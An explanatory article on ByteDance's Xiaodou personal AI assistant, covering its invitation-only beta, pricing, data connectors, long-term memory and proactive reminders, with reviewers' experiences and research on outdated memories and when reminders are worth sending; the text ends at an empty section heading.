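# Xiaodou, ByteDance's personal AI assistant, and its invitation-only beta

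## What ByteDance released and who can use it

Xiaodou (小豆, "little bean") is an AI personal assistant from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. ByteDance's Doubao team opened it to invited users on 24 November 2026, as an app separate from the team's chatbot, Doubao. People can chat with Xiaodou and connect it to their calendar, text messages, work documents and short-video account. It then sends reminders without being asked, keeps track of errands over days or weeks, and calls restaurants and shops for them.

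ByteDance describes Xiaodou as an exploratory product and says its abilities will gradually reach the main Doubao app. Ziniu News (紫牛新闻) printed the fullest version of the company's statement in *豆包个人AI助理产品“小豆”开启邀请制公测* (2026). TechNode noted in *ByteDance opens invitation-only beta for Xiaodou personal AI assistant* (2026) that ByteDance gave no timetable for the Doubao rollout or for opening Xiaodou to everyone. Other launch-day coverage adds little independent confirmation. Beijing Daily (北京日报) published *豆包“上新”，个人AI助力“小豆”开启公测* (2026) within the same hour as the Ziniu News report, and the two share whole sentences, so both outlets almost certainly worked from one company text.

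Zhang Yiming and Liang Rubo started ByteDance in 2012 with Toutiao, a news aggregator. Fortune attributes the company's global size to Douyin, a Chinese short-video app launched in 2016, and TikTok, its international sister app, launched a year later. Douyin also sells goods and local services, such as restaurant vouchers. Doubao is ByteDance's main AI product and, according to Fortune, leads the Chinese consumer market. Feishu, the company's workplace suite, holds documents, meeting notes and calendars, according to eWeek's *ByteDance Doubao Work* (2026), which covers ByteDance's agent for office work rather than Xiaodou.

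Xiaodou is what the industry calls a personal agent, an AI system that keeps knowledge of one user and acts for that user over time, whereas a chatbot mostly answers questions. *实测字节小豆* (2026), a review by 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of the news site Phoenix (Phoenix Tech from here on), explains why this is difficult. When someone asks a chatbot a question, the question helps the model determine which material to read. An assistant that contacts the user unprompted has to select the material without a question to guide it, and also judge whether the matter is worth the user's attention.

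ByteDance's demonstration video uses cat food as an example. When the user opens a bag, Xiaodou records this and estimates from daily use how much is left. When the food runs low, Xiaodou sends a message offering to restock. Once the user confirms, it places the order and sets a reminder for the following month. A chatbot could make the same estimate if asked, but in the video the user doesn't have to think of asking. The video shows what ByteDance wants the app to do but doesn't show how often it succeeds.

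### The first three reviews

Much of the outside evidence about Xiaodou's behaviour comes from three people who tried it in its first week. The technology site ifanr (爱范儿) published *实测小豆* (2026) on the evening of launch day. Phoenix Tech's review followed on 25 November, after 24 hours of use. The technology column Tech Fox (科技狐) published *全网一码难求，豆包小豆究竟咋回事* (2026) on 28 November, after about two days of use.

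Each review describes one person's experience with one account, which matters more than usual for a personal agent because its output depends on the user's data. The ifanr reviewer tests AI products for a living and logged in with an existing Doubao account, so Xiaodou had access to a work history from the start. Phoenix Tech's reviewer publishes videos on Douyin and keeps a large, untidy store of research in Feishu. Tech Fox's reviewer wears an Apple Watch. Someone who uses none of these products would probably see a much emptier app.

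The reviews also cover a short period compared with the length of the jobs Xiaodou is supposed to do. For example, the ifanr reviewer set up a health plan with a report due every Monday morning and published the review on a Tuesday. A review that quick can show that the app accepts such a task, but not whether the reports keep coming or are useful by the fourth week.

The reviewers saw some of what they report directly (pages, task cards, finished files and transcripts of phone calls) and learned some of it by asking Xiaodou. When Phoenix Tech's reviewer asked where an unexpected reminder had come from, Xiaodou replied that connecting Feishu had triggered a routine background check, and it showed what it said were the commands involved. It also answered questions about which ByteDance apps it could read and whether its tasks run in parallel. A language model can give a fluent but wrong account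 of the software around it, and the reviewer had no way to verify the reply. The answers may well be right, but they are weaker evidence than a technical description from ByteDance would be.

### The app's four pages

A bar at the bottom of the screen leads to four pages. Phoenix Tech's reviewer found the design very similar to that of Muse, the personal agent Meta launched in September 2026.

The app opens on the chat page, where the user can type or speak, assign tasks and get the results in the same conversation. The Doubao cartoon character sits at the top, and Tech Fox noticed that its animation changes with the status of the task Xiaodou is working on. If the user connects Apple's health app, the chat page can also chart a week of exercise.

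The next page, "guess what you want" (猜你想要), holds recommendation cards. The cards ifanr's reviewer received included industry news, a debate among film-makers about AI and an open course on the history of Chinese architecture. A card usually has a button that lets the user ask Xiaodou to do something further, such as research the topic or compare restaurants and find a time to go. This button is the main visible difference from an ordinary content feed, which is meant only to be watched or read.

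The "Follow up for you" (帮你跟进) page lists standing tasks, which Xiaodou keeps running until a set time, until a condition is met or until the user stops them. Each task has a card showing its goal, schedule and latest progress, and the page sorts tasks into active, paused and finished. Users who don't know what to ask for can start from a template. The ifanr reviewer saw templates for concert ticket sales, policy announcements, industry briefings, share-price alerts and weekly reports from Feishu. Users can change how often a task runs and what triggers it.

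The last page, "about you" (关于你), starts with a summary of what Xiaodou has stored about the user, which the user can correct in ordinary language. Below that, the page lists the connectors, the links through which Xiaodou reads or changes data in other apps and on the phone. Tech Fox's reviewer guessed, plausibly, that the recommendation cards draw on the summary.

### Platforms and prices

Xiaodou runs on iPhones and Android phones. DoNews' *豆包AI个人助理“小豆”开启邀请制公测* (2026), published at 11:17 on launch day, incorrectly limited the app to iOS. A disclaimer under the notice states that an AI model generated the text automatically. Forty minutes later, 凤凰网科技's *豆包推出独立AI个人助理“小豆”* (2026) directed readers to both the Apple and Android app stores, and Tech Fox's review confirmed both versions on 28 November. Huawei's operating system, HarmonyOS, had no version of its own at that point, so people with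 HarmonyOS phones could use Xiaodou only through Zhuoyitong (卓易通), a compatibility app.

Phoenix Tech's news report also describes the App Store page. The iOS version went up on 23 November, a day before the announcement, and the developer's name on the page is Beijing Chuntian Zhiyun Technology (北京春田知韵科技有限公司), which is worth knowing for anyone checking that they have the right app. The same page lists a free plan and three paid ones:

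| Plan | Per month | Per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 68 yuan | 688 yuan |
| Enhanced | 200 yuan | 2,048 yuan |
| Premium | 500 yuan | 5,088 yuan |

Paying by the year saves about 15% on each plan. Phoenix Tech lists the prices but not what each plan includes, and the launch coverage describes the free allowance only as "a certain amount". New users therefore can't tell in advance how many tasks or phone calls the free plan covers, or when they would need a subscription.

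### One code per user

Anyone can download Xiaodou, but only people with an invitation code can use it. ByteDance limited the number of places at the start. Each new user gets the free allowance. Ziniu News reported that inviting a friend earns more of it, while Wei and Lu (魏 and 鲁, 2026), in *豆包旗下AI个人助理小豆开启公测*, wrote only that it gives users a chance to earn more.

According to Tech Fox, each user has one invitation code to give away, and a friend who registers with it receives one in turn, which limits how fast the beta can grow. Codes quickly became scarce. Someone built a website for catching them as they appeared, other people resold theirs, and Tech Fox's reviewer had a hard time getting one.

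To see why the rule has this effect, suppose ByteDance admits 1,000 people directly. In each round, the newest users pass on their codes, and everyone who receives one joins. The table gives the total number of users under three assumptions.

| Rounds completed | One code each, all used | Two codes each, all used | One code each, 80% used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 1,800 |
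| 2 | 3,000 | 7,000 | 2,440 |
| 5 | 6,000 | 63,000 | 3,689 |
| 10 | 11,000 | 2,047,000 | 4,571 |

With one code each, every round adds the same 1,000 people, and ten rounds give 11,000 users. With two codes each, every round brings in twice as many newcomers as the one before, and the total passes two million. The number that decides the outcome is *r*, the average number of newcomers that each user brings in: codes per person multiplied by the share of codes that people use. Starting from *N* users, the total after *n* rounds is

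*N* × (1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*ⁿ).

This sum grows faster and faster if *r* is above 1, and at a constant rate if *r* is exactly 1. If *r* is below 1, it levels off at *N* / (1 − *r*). For example, if *N* is 1,000, each user gets one code and 80% of the codes are used, then *r* is 0.8 and the limit is 1,000 / 0.2, or 5,000 users.

Under a strict one-code rule, *r*, the average number of people each user brings in, can never exceed 1. In practice it will be somewhat lower, since some people lose interest or never pass their code on. Invitations alone therefore can't keep the beta growing, and ByteDance controls its size almost entirely through the number of people it admits directly. The company has published neither that number nor the current total. Resale only moves codes from people who don't care about them to people who do, which pushes *r* closer to 1 but not past it. The extra allowance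 for inviting a friend also raises *r*, although a user with only one code could presumably earn it just once.

Admitting users slowly makes sense because Xiaodou reads private data and phones businesses, and a fault in either function would be much easier to contain among thousands of users than among Doubao's hundreds of millions. TechNode similarly interprets the separate app as a way for ByteDance to test personal-agent features before releasing them more widely. ByteDance has not given this as its reason for the one-code rule.

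"Public beta" sounds like an odd name for an app that requires an invitation. The Chinese phrase is 邀请制公测, literally "invitation-based public test". Chinese software companies commonly use *gongce* (公测, public test) in contrast to *neice* (内测, internal test), which usually means a trial among staff or a group the company has picked. Xiaodou falls between the two. ByteDance doesn't explain in its statement why it uses *gongce*, but the most likely reason is that the company doesn't pick most of the testers. The app and its prices are visible in the public app stores, and newcomers can join with a code from any existing user, even a stranger selling one. They still needed a code when Tech Fox published on 28 November.

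## How Xiaodou collects and remembers personal information

Xiaodou can have a good deal of information about a user before their first conversation. It had already used the Doubao history of ifanr's reviewer to describe the reviewer's work, which included writing commercial copy, testing AI products and asking for code that runs from a single file. It also listed recent experiments with cloth simulation and retro interface animation. Because most of what people do happens outside a chat window, Xiaodou also offers to connect to other apps and data on the phone.

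### What users can connect

| Source | What reviewers saw Xiaodou use |
| --- | --- |
| Doubao account | Earlier conversations, condensed into a profile (ifanr) |
| Douyin | Videos the user had watched or saved, and the user's own posts (Phoenix Tech) |
| Feishu | Recent documents and tables; Xiaodou can also create new ones (Phoenix Tech) |
| Apple's health app | Exercise and sleep, including data from an Apple Watch (Tech Fox) |
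| Text messages | News of a parcel the user had failed to collect (Tech Fox) |
| Calendar, contacts, call records, location, Baidu's cloud drive | Two reviews list these connectors, but neither describes a result that clearly came from one |

The company's launch statement, as Ziniu News printed it, describes Xiaodou as using connected apps after the user authorises this.

Xiaodou also has plug-ins for outside services. In its review, ifanr found ones for ride-hailing, flights and trains, office tools (WeCom, DingTalk, Tencent Docs, Notion and GitHub), and financial data from Wind. Several of these services belong to ByteDance's rivals Tencent and Alibaba. ifanr did not test the plug-ins, so how much data each one passes to Xiaodou is unknown.

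Not everyone will see the same list of connectors. Tech Fox's reviewer found that Baidu's cloud drive was the main third-party option, but had seen other users post about more. ifanr wrote that the available functions depend on the device and on what the user has authorised. For example, Tech Fox's reviewer had an Apple Watch that supplied sleep readings, whereas ifanr's reviewer had connected neither a health app nor a wristband, and Xiaodou suggested a short daily report in the user's own words instead. Phone systems also differ in what they let apps read. Apple doesn't normally give outside apps access to the message inbox or the call log, so those two connectors may well do less on an iPhone, but none of the reviews sorts its list by phone.

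### Where the access stops

Xiaodou can't read personal data from many of ByteDance's apps. Phoenix Tech's reviewer asked it about five of them: Hongguo (short dramas), Fanqie (novels), Jianying (video editing), Jimeng (AI images and video) and Toutiao (news). Xiaodou replied that the reviewer's test environment had no connector for personal data from any of the five. It said it could search for public information about these services but couldn't open the reviewer's viewing history, saved items or editing projects. The only evidence for this is Xiaodou's own answer, though it would be odd for a product to understate its access.

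Some data from a connected app may also not be available to Xiaodou. When the same reviewer asked Xiaodou to analyze a Douyin account, it examined the 16 latest posts. It had the number of likes, saves, comments and shares for each, but the interface returned no view counts. The reviewer then asked about completion rates (how many viewers watch to the end), traffic sources, how many viewers became followers, and the full comment sections of competing accounts. Xiaodou's answers to these questions also showed many limits.

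Missing view counts matter more than they might seem to. The number of likes a video gets is

likes = views × share of viewers who like it.

Without the view count, a high number of likes could mean that the video appealed to its viewers or just that Douyin showed it to a lot of people. Suppose one video has 500 likes from 10,000 views and another has 800 likes from 80,000 views. A creator who copied the second because it had more likes would probably be copying the wrong one, since only 1% of its viewers liked it, compared with 5% for the first. Some comparisons still work without views, such as saves divided by likes, which gives a rough idea of which posts people found useful enough to keep. But the four numbers can't show whether viewers left during the opening seconds, which is one of the first things a creator would want to fix.

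Phoenix Tech's reviewer wanted specific advice on openings and structure but got a light summary and some topic ideas. A better model wouldn't help much, because it wouldn't receive the necessary data either.

### How an assistant's memory works

A language model starts each conversation with no trace of the last unless other software, called long-term memory, keeps a record. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025), a test of commercial memory systems, divides the work of that software into extracting, updating and retrieving memories and then answering with them. For example, if a user asking for a recipe mentions that her daughter has become vegetarian, the software might extract that fact and retrieve it the next time she asks for a recipe.

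1. A model reads the conversation and extracts what seems worth keeping, such as "The user's daughter is vegetarian." It drops most of the rest.
2. The system stores this as a line of text, often with a date and other labels. Many systems also store a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the line, so that software can compare it with other text.
3. Weeks later, the user asks for a restaurant for a family dinner. The system searches for stored lines close in meaning to the request and adds the best matches to the text that the model reads before it answers.
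4. If the daughter starts eating fish, the system has to find the old line and revise or delete it.

The third step can return outdated facts when a user's life changes, because it searches by similarity, and an old fact and its replacement are on the same subject. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) gives the example of a system that has stored that the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for Bora-Hansgrohe and, later, that he rides for TotalEnergies. When someone asks which team he rides for now, both lines match the question about equally well, so which one comes first is close to chance. Across 468 test facts that had changed over time, a standard search put an outdated version first 53% of the time.

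Sorting by date helps, but only partly. When Murshed sorted the top two matches by date, the current fact came first 93% of the time, up from 46%. The old fact usually still reached the model alongside the new one, and one of the two models tested then answered worse than it had with unsorted results. Overwriting the old fact avoids this, but only if the software recognises that two sentences are about the same fact, which it often fails to do. One common method treats sentences as the same fact if they are similar enough. It put the current fact first 86% of the time when every sentence used a person's full name, but only 51% when later sentences used a short form, such as "Ebrard" for the politician Marcelo Ebrard. Murshed's facts mostly concern public figures and organisations. People talking about themselves use much vaguer phrases, like "the new place", so I expect matching to be even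 harder for a personal assistant.

### What is known about Xiaodou's memory

None of this describes Xiaodou specifically. ByteDance says one of the app's main strengths is using memory to understand users better, but it hasn't explained which conversations produce a memory, how long memories last, or whether each one has a date and a source. Reviewers could see only the summary on the "about you" page.

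Users can correct that summary or add preferences in ordinary language, which is easier than hunting through settings. It is unclear how Xiaodou processes these changes. If it rebuilds the summary from old Doubao conversations, a corrected mistake could return, and no reviewer used the app long enough to see whether this happens.

Phoenix Tech's reviewer told Xiaodou that old records might mislead it. Xiaodou agreed that they could cause it to send outdated reminders, make wrong default assumptions and mix up conclusions from different versions of a document. It advised marking finished or abandoned work and regularly clearing out old memories. The reviewer accepted that this would work but pointed out that it makes the user responsible for maintaining the assistant's memory.

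### How a profile goes wrong

Parts of the summary that ifanr's reviewer read didn't match the reviewer's actual job. The review doesn't specify which parts, but the mismatch may come from the reviewer's work testing AI products. A tester might ask for a cloth simulation just to see whether the model can produce one, which would make the chat history look much like a graphics programmer's.

Guesses like this do the most harm when the system stores them as facts. Tech Policy Press' *Forget Me, Forget Me Not* describes agent memories as typically being inferences about the user, written in ordinary language and reused as context. "The user is a programmer" reads the same whether the user said it or a model guessed it, so a model that reads the line a month later can't distinguish the two. An ifanr essay, *豆包加入个人助理之战* (2026), gives several examples of how an assistant could guess wrong. A person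 working late types that they never want to do this job again, and the assistant starts sending vacancies. Someone watches food videos three nights in a row because they are dieting and hungry, and the assistant offers late-night takeaway. Dozens of programming books might mean a career change or a child at university.

A correct memory can also go out of date without anyone mentioning it. Xiaodou reminded Phoenix Tech's reviewer about a project that was already finished, because the Feishu document was old. The reviewer's Feishu also holds half-researched topics and ideas that seemed good for a day or two. People mention new plans more often than they mention dropping old ones, so a store of memories tends to fill up with abandoned plans.

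Phoenix Tech's reviewer also found that Xiaodou gave too much weight to one part of their work. When the reviewer asked what else it could do for them, it kept returning to their Douyin account about careers, with advice on job hunting, interviews and career videos. The account is real, but it is only part of the reviewer's work and didn't fully reflect what mattered most to them at the time. A Douyin account produces tidy data, with dated posts and four counts for each, while someone's most pressing concern may appear in one badly named document or nowhere at all. An assistant that judges a subject's importance by the amount of data on it will misjudge the user's priorities, even if all its facts are correct.

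### Labelling each memory

One remedy is to record where each memory came from and how far to trust it. *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), by the Global Memory Workshop, sets out the fullest version. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab published it after a two-day meeting in March organised by the Gates Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation, Amazon's cloud business AWS and Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. In the report's design, each memory is a readable line of text with a timestamp, source, category and confidence level. The system must keep what users have declared strictly apart from what a model has inferred, and users must be able to see and correct the inferences. These rules are meant to keep the system from treating a passing phase as a lasting part of someone's identity.

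Such entries might have looked like this for Phoenix Tech's reviewer. These examples are invented, because nobody outside ByteDance knows how Xiaodou stores this information.

| Memory | Source | Date | Type | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs a Douyin account about careers | Douyin | Last post over seven weeks ago | Observed | High |
| Works mainly on career advice | Douyin posts | Same | Inferred | Low |
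| Video research project still lacks five images | Feishu document | Date of last edit | Observed in document | Medium, may be out of date |

With labels like these, an assistant would have reason to ask whether the project was still active before sending a list of missing images. It could also see that it had inferred the reviewer's job from a single app.

Labels have limits, though. A date records when the system learned a fact, which can be long before or after it stopped being true. The confidence level presumably comes from a model too, and a model that misreads a late-night complaint may still assign its reading high confidence. The workshop proposed a design but didn't test it, so the report is better evidence of what memory systems lack than of how much labels would improve them.

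### Tests of whether assistants update old facts

No one has published a test of this kind on Xiaodou. The closest evidence comes from studies of other models and memory products, of which the most relevant is by Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*. They wrote 400 scenarios in which something a user says makes an earlier statement untrue without contradicting it outright. In some, both statements are about the same thing: a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In others, the assistant has to work out a consequence. A user who cycles to work breaks a leg, for instance, and so presumably can't cycle for a while. The researchers buried both statements in long conversation histories on other subjects and asked three questions about each scenario:

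- Does the user still cycle to work?
- Since the user rides every day, can you draw up a maintenance plan for the bike?
- Can you suggest a commute for this week?

The first question asks directly about the old fact, the second wrongly assumes that it still holds, and the third requires the assistant to notice the change unprompted. These are the results for some of the systems, averaged over both kinds of scenario:

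| System | Direct question | False assumption | Unprompted use | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with Mem0 | 10.3% | 0.5% | 14.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini with the researchers' prototype | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

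Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro usually identified a fact as outdated when asked about it, but in most cases relied on the same fact when the user assumed it was still true. This is worrying for a personal agent because people make requests that assume facts far more often than they ask an assistant about its memory.

Adding a memory product helped surprisingly little. LightMem, the best of the five existing ones, retrieved the new information in about three quarters of cases for the first two questions. But when a new statement arrived and LightMem found the old memory, it classified the old memory as needing an update only 3.3% of the time. Otherwise, both versions stayed in the store with nothing to show which was current. Each time the researchers' prototype receives new information, it immediately looks for older memories that might be affected, including ones on related subjects, and keeps,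 replaces or retires them or marks them as uncertain. This raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0% with the same underlying model.

I'd treat the exact scores with some caution because the researchers designed both the test and the winning prototype, and the memory products ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest suggests that stronger models help a lot, so an assistant built on a current model would probably do better. Memory methods have also kept improving. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) describes a repair method that raised a score on STALE's strict protocol from 0.686 to 0.736, but did not help on a harder set of cases.

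HaluMem tested a simpler skill, whether a memory product changes the right entry when a user's circumstances change. Chen and colleagues created 20 fictional users with careers, health problems and shifting tastes, and fed their conversations to five products one session at a time. MemOS made 62% of the updates correctly, Zep 47%, Mem0 about 25%, Supermemory 16% and Memobase 5%. Some of the researchers work for MemTensor, which makes MemOS. In almost all the failures, the product missed the change altogether rather than recording something false, in many cases because it had never stored the original fact. Mem0's score fell to between 1% and 2% when the researchers mixed in far more irrelevant conversation.

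Preferences about the assistant's own behaviour seem even harder to handle. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated four users based on television characters, with 99 sessions each over four months. The users differed on questions such as when the agent should ask before acting, and some wanted it to behave differently at work and at home. Memory systems that search for relevant entries were no better at choosing the preferred behaviour than an agent with no memory. A system that kept its notes in files did better, but it applied preferences from one setting in the other. Xiaodou combines Feishu with Douyin and private text messages, so it could easily have the same problem.

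When two memories conflict, it often makes sense to ask the user, but models aren't especially good at that. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) found that five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, were better at recognising such conflicts than at expressing suitable doubt or asking for clarification.

### The cost of leaving

An assistant that has learned about its user is hard to replace, even with a better one. ifanr's essay compares a new agent to a stranger on the first day of a job, who doesn't know which relative is lactose intolerant or that the user has tried and abandoned three diets in six months. According to 中财网's *字节小豆公测启动 个人Agent落地加速生态优势凸显* (2026), an unnamed institution argued in a research note that deeper memory makes Xiaodou's users less likely to switch and more willing to pay.

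Google has tried to lower this barrier for people moving to Gemini. According to the ifanr essay, users of its import tool can either ask their old assistant to describe them and paste the description into Gemini, or upload an archive of past chats. The description is short and contains only what the old assistant included, along with any mistakes. The archive is more complete, but Gemini then has to infer which habits still apply and which were temporary, a task the models in the STALE tests had difficulty with. Neither method would carry over live connections to other apps, so the user would presumably have to set those up again.

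Moving memory properly between assistants would take shared standards as well as a file. The Global Memory Workshop called for a common format for preferences, goals and facts that keeps their sources, dates and uncertainty, and for standard ways for different assistants to read, change and delete entries. Users would grant each service access to certain categories and could withdraw it later, and a log would record who had read what. In the report's example, a pupil who changes maths apps lets the new one see her maths progress and learning preferences, so it can start from her current level on the first day. *Robust AI Personalization Controls* (Shah, South and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed a similar protocol, and the lab now runs a research initiative on the standards and software it would need.

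The idea is older than AI assistants. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, has spent years promoting Solid, a system in which people keep their data in personal stores called pods and let apps read from them. The workshop's report attributes Solid's slow progress to the difficulty of hosting a pod, a shortage of compatible apps and poor support for setting permissions in ordinary language. ifanr's essay attributes it to the big platforms, which have little reason to give up the data that keeps their users from leaving. Language models could ease the problems the report lists, since people can now state preferences and limits in a sentence, but this doesn't change the platforms' incentives. The report acknowledges that the companies best placed to build rich memories gain the most from keeping them closed.

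Neither ByteDance's launch statement nor any of the three reviews mentions a way to export Xiaodou's memory. A user could copy the "about you" summary or ask Xiaodou to write a description, which would be enough for an import like Google's. If the user switched assistants, documents in Feishu and appointments in the phone's calendar would stay where they are, and the new assistant could read them if it had the right connector. Years of Doubao conversations and Douyin viewing would be much harder to transfer. That history ties people to ByteDance more than to Xiaodou, and they would probably keep its benefit if they moved back to Doubao once it gained Xiaodou's abilities.

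## How Xiaodou decides what to raise unasked

According to the company statement that Ziniu News printed, Xiaodou's unprompted messages cover health summaries, price drops, vouchers about to expire and clashes in the calendar, and they come with suggestions for what to do. ByteDance hasn't published how Xiaodou chooses what to raise, but any assistant offering this kind of service has to go through roughly these steps:

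1. Something triggers a check, such as a new text message, a newly connected app or a set time of day.
2. The assistant reads some of the connected data and looks for anything the user might want to know.
3. It judges whether any of this deserves the user's attention now.
4. It sends a message or stays silent. If it sends one, it also has to choose between mentioning the matter, preparing something and acting.

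Users see Xiaodou's checks only when they lead to a message. If Xiaodou overlooks an expiring voucher, nothing appears, so a reviewer can spot a useless reminder far more easily than a missing one.

Answering a question avoids most of the third step, because someone who asks when a voucher expires has already decided that the date matters and that now is a good time to hear it.

A video feed chooses what to show without being asked, but it only has to predict what someone will watch, and the viewer can dismiss a bad guess with one swipe. According to ifanr's reviewer, a personal agent also needs to understand why people need a piece of information and what they plan to do with it. Conversations can reveal some of this. In an example from ifanr's essay, someone tells a chatbot that they want to change jobs but fear a gap in their income, which no viewing history would show.

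Xiaodou's "guess what you want" page is closer to a feed. It showed Tech Fox's reviewer cards about modifications and a passenger-transport expansion for the game Euro Truck Simulator 2. The reviewer was shocked by the match, having seen the game only occasionally on Douyin and mostly followed it on another video site. Xiaodou predicted an interest well, but it didn't have to judge whether anything needed doing. The cards also appear only when the user opens the page, so a wrong one does less harm than a wrong notification.

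### Three suggestions that reviewers liked

Tech Fox's reviewer worked late one evening and got home too late to collect a parcel from the parcel station. Xiaodou learned of this from text messages on the phone and sent a reminder the next day, as the reviewer was typing the opening of the review. This is close to an ideal case for a proactive assistant because the reminder concerns a specific item that the user can still collect. The review doesn't show the texts, so it is unclear whether Xiaodou read that the parcel was still waiting or inferred it.

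On another morning, the same reviewer woke to find that Xiaodou had read their Apple Watch sleep data, noticed a poor night and suggested improvements without being asked. One tap saved a reminder to go to bed earlier that evening. People usually know when they have slept badly, so the ready-made reminder was probably more useful than being told about the bad night.

The most elaborate suggestion went to Phoenix Tech's reviewer, who publishes videos on Douyin. Xiaodou recommended a Douyin event for creators called Vibe知识大赏, roughly "Vibe Knowledge Showcase". It reported that the reviewer had watched more than 20 videos about the event on 22 and 23 November, as well as two tutorials on making such videos. It summarised the rules and the deadline, and noted that the reviewer hadn't posted for over seven weeks. It also proposed two topics, based on the likes and saves of their earlier career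 videos and on similar successful entries.

The reviewer found this suggestion more valuable than the few extra videos they would have expected from Douyin's feed. The evidence for it was also fairly good. People have less reason to watch tutorials unless they are thinking of taking part, although twenty videos in two days might only mean that Douyin was promoting the event heavily. But ByteDance benefits when an inactive creator starts posting again, and the reviewer doesn't say whether they entered.

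All three suggestions relied on recent information: a parcel missed the evening before, the night that had just ended, and two days of viewing.

### The research project that was already finished

Phoenix Tech's reviewer had only just connected Feishu when Xiaodou sent a message about a research project on AI videos. It warned that five high-priority places for images were still empty, and listed original overseas posts to find, screenshots to download and old links to recheck. The reviewer had never mentioned the project to Xiaodou and was at first pleasantly surprised. But they had already finished the project and hadn't updated the document.

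The reviewer saw the message, knew when it arrived and knew the true state of the project, but the explanation of how the message came about is Xiaodou's own. According to Xiaodou, a routine background check looked through recent files and found the document and a related table, and Xiaodou wrote the reminder from the status of each item. The details in the message make it almost certain that Xiaodou read those files, and the timing fits a check triggered by the new connection. It is much less certain that such checks are routine, because the reviewer described only one.

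Xiaodou seems to have read the document correctly. Its mistake was to treat an empty place in a table as a job that still needed doing. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *ProMemAgent*, set out what else has to be true. In their definition, a person needs help with something they meant to do only if

- they formed the intention in the first place,
- nothing has settled it since, and
- they can act on it now.

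The table was good evidence that the reviewer had once intended to find five images, but not that they still wanted them, since people often stop updating a document once the work is over.

Searching for unfinished items makes this problem worse. Suppose someone has documents for 20 projects, of which 4 are active and 16 are finished or abandoned. All 4 active projects have gaps, and so do 4 of the others, because the owner never tidied them up. A search for gaps finds all 8, so half the reminders are useless even if the assistant reads every document perfectly.

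Xiaodou's advice to mark finished work and clear out old records would have prevented the reminder about the images. It is reasonable for a handful of large projects but a poor general solution, because an assistant that finds forgotten matters is most useful to people who don't keep their records in order. Users have to remember that an old document exists before they can clear it out, and deleting it may lose research they want to use again. A "finished" label only helps if the model acts on it, and Chao and colleagues found that models often identify information as outdated and still rely on it.

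The assistant could ask whether the project was still active, which would take much less effort from the user. It could also look for signs of completion elsewhere, such as a published article or a message delivering the final version. Xu and colleagues built a system that does something similar. Whenever a new event arrives, the system looks for earlier matters that the event might have settled and links them to it.

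They tested it on 1,000 invented timelines of 200 everyday events each. On average, about 115 events passed between a person forming an intention and the system having to decide. In some timelines the person had already dealt with the matter, as in the Feishu case. The system beat the best of 19 alternatives by 9.7 points on F1, a score that falls with both unwanted and missed suggestions. But it creates a link only when the later event contains explicit evidence, so it would not have helped if the reviewer had finished the project and no connected app had recorded it.

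### When a reminder is worth sending

ifanr's reviewer thought that both the pace and the content of Xiaodou's messages needed work, and expected it to take time to learn when to stay quiet. A simple model shows what that judgement involves. Suppose a useful reminder is worth *b* to the user, a useless one costs *c*, and silence counts as zero. If *p* is the chance that the reminder will be useful, sending it is worth on average

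*p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *c*.

This is positive when

*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

For example, if *b* is 3 and *c* is 1, the assistant should speak when the chance of being useful is above 1/4 (25%). If *c* rises to 6 because the user is in a meeting, the threshold rises to 6/9 (about 67%). In the example with 20 projects, half the reminders were useful, so sending them makes sense when *c* is 1 but not when it is 6.

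This is a general way to think about interruptions, and ByteDance hasn't said publicly whether Xiaodou uses anything like it. Useless reminders also take time to read, and someone who gets too many may turn notifications off and then miss the one about the parcel.

Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, built a working system around a similar rule. They separate the chance that the user needs help from the chance that the user will accept it. Their system speaks only if the chance of acceptance is at least

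cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + chance of need × cost of missed help).

If the user certainly needs help, this rule is the same as the simple one, with the penalty for missed help replacing *b*. With penalties of 1 and 3, the threshold is again 25%, but it rises to 40% if the chance that the user needs help is only 50%. When the estimated chance of acceptance is close to the threshold, the system checks again, more slowly, before deciding.

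Estimating the probabilities is harder than applying the formula. In one of the researchers' experiments, a fixed threshold of 50% achieved an F1 score of 81%, compared with 70% for the threshold that varied with need. They attribute the lower score to poorly calibrated estimates of need, meaning that the stated probabilities didn't match how often people needed help. An assistant that is 90% sure about every unfinished document will send all the reminders whether the threshold is 25% or 67%.

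### How researchers decide that a suggestion was wanted

No one has published a controlled test of Xiaodou's proactive messages. Researchers have tested other assistants, but they have defined a wanted suggestion in quite different ways.

Fu and colleagues had three language models vote on whether the user needed help and would accept it. The vote matched the consensus of seven volunteers on 89% of a sample of 229 events. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) instead used a model to play the user, who could accept a proposal, reject it or look for more information first. The last response suggests that the assistant spoke too early, for instance by proposing a meeting before the user had opened the email about it. But in 62% to 80% of cases, the simulation reached its ten-turn limit while the user was still gathering information.

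Some uncertainty remains even with human judges. *ProAgent* (2025), which describes an assistant that uses data from wearable devices, gives the example of price comparisons offered while someone is browsing products, some of which the test counted as errors though users might find them reasonable. The system made fewer unnecessary offers once it used preferences inferred from people's feedback. For *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), 30 people who regularly used language models judged 14 written scenarios. This is easier to organise than a field study but can't reproduce the annoyance of being interrupted while working.

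### How often assistants speak at the wrong time

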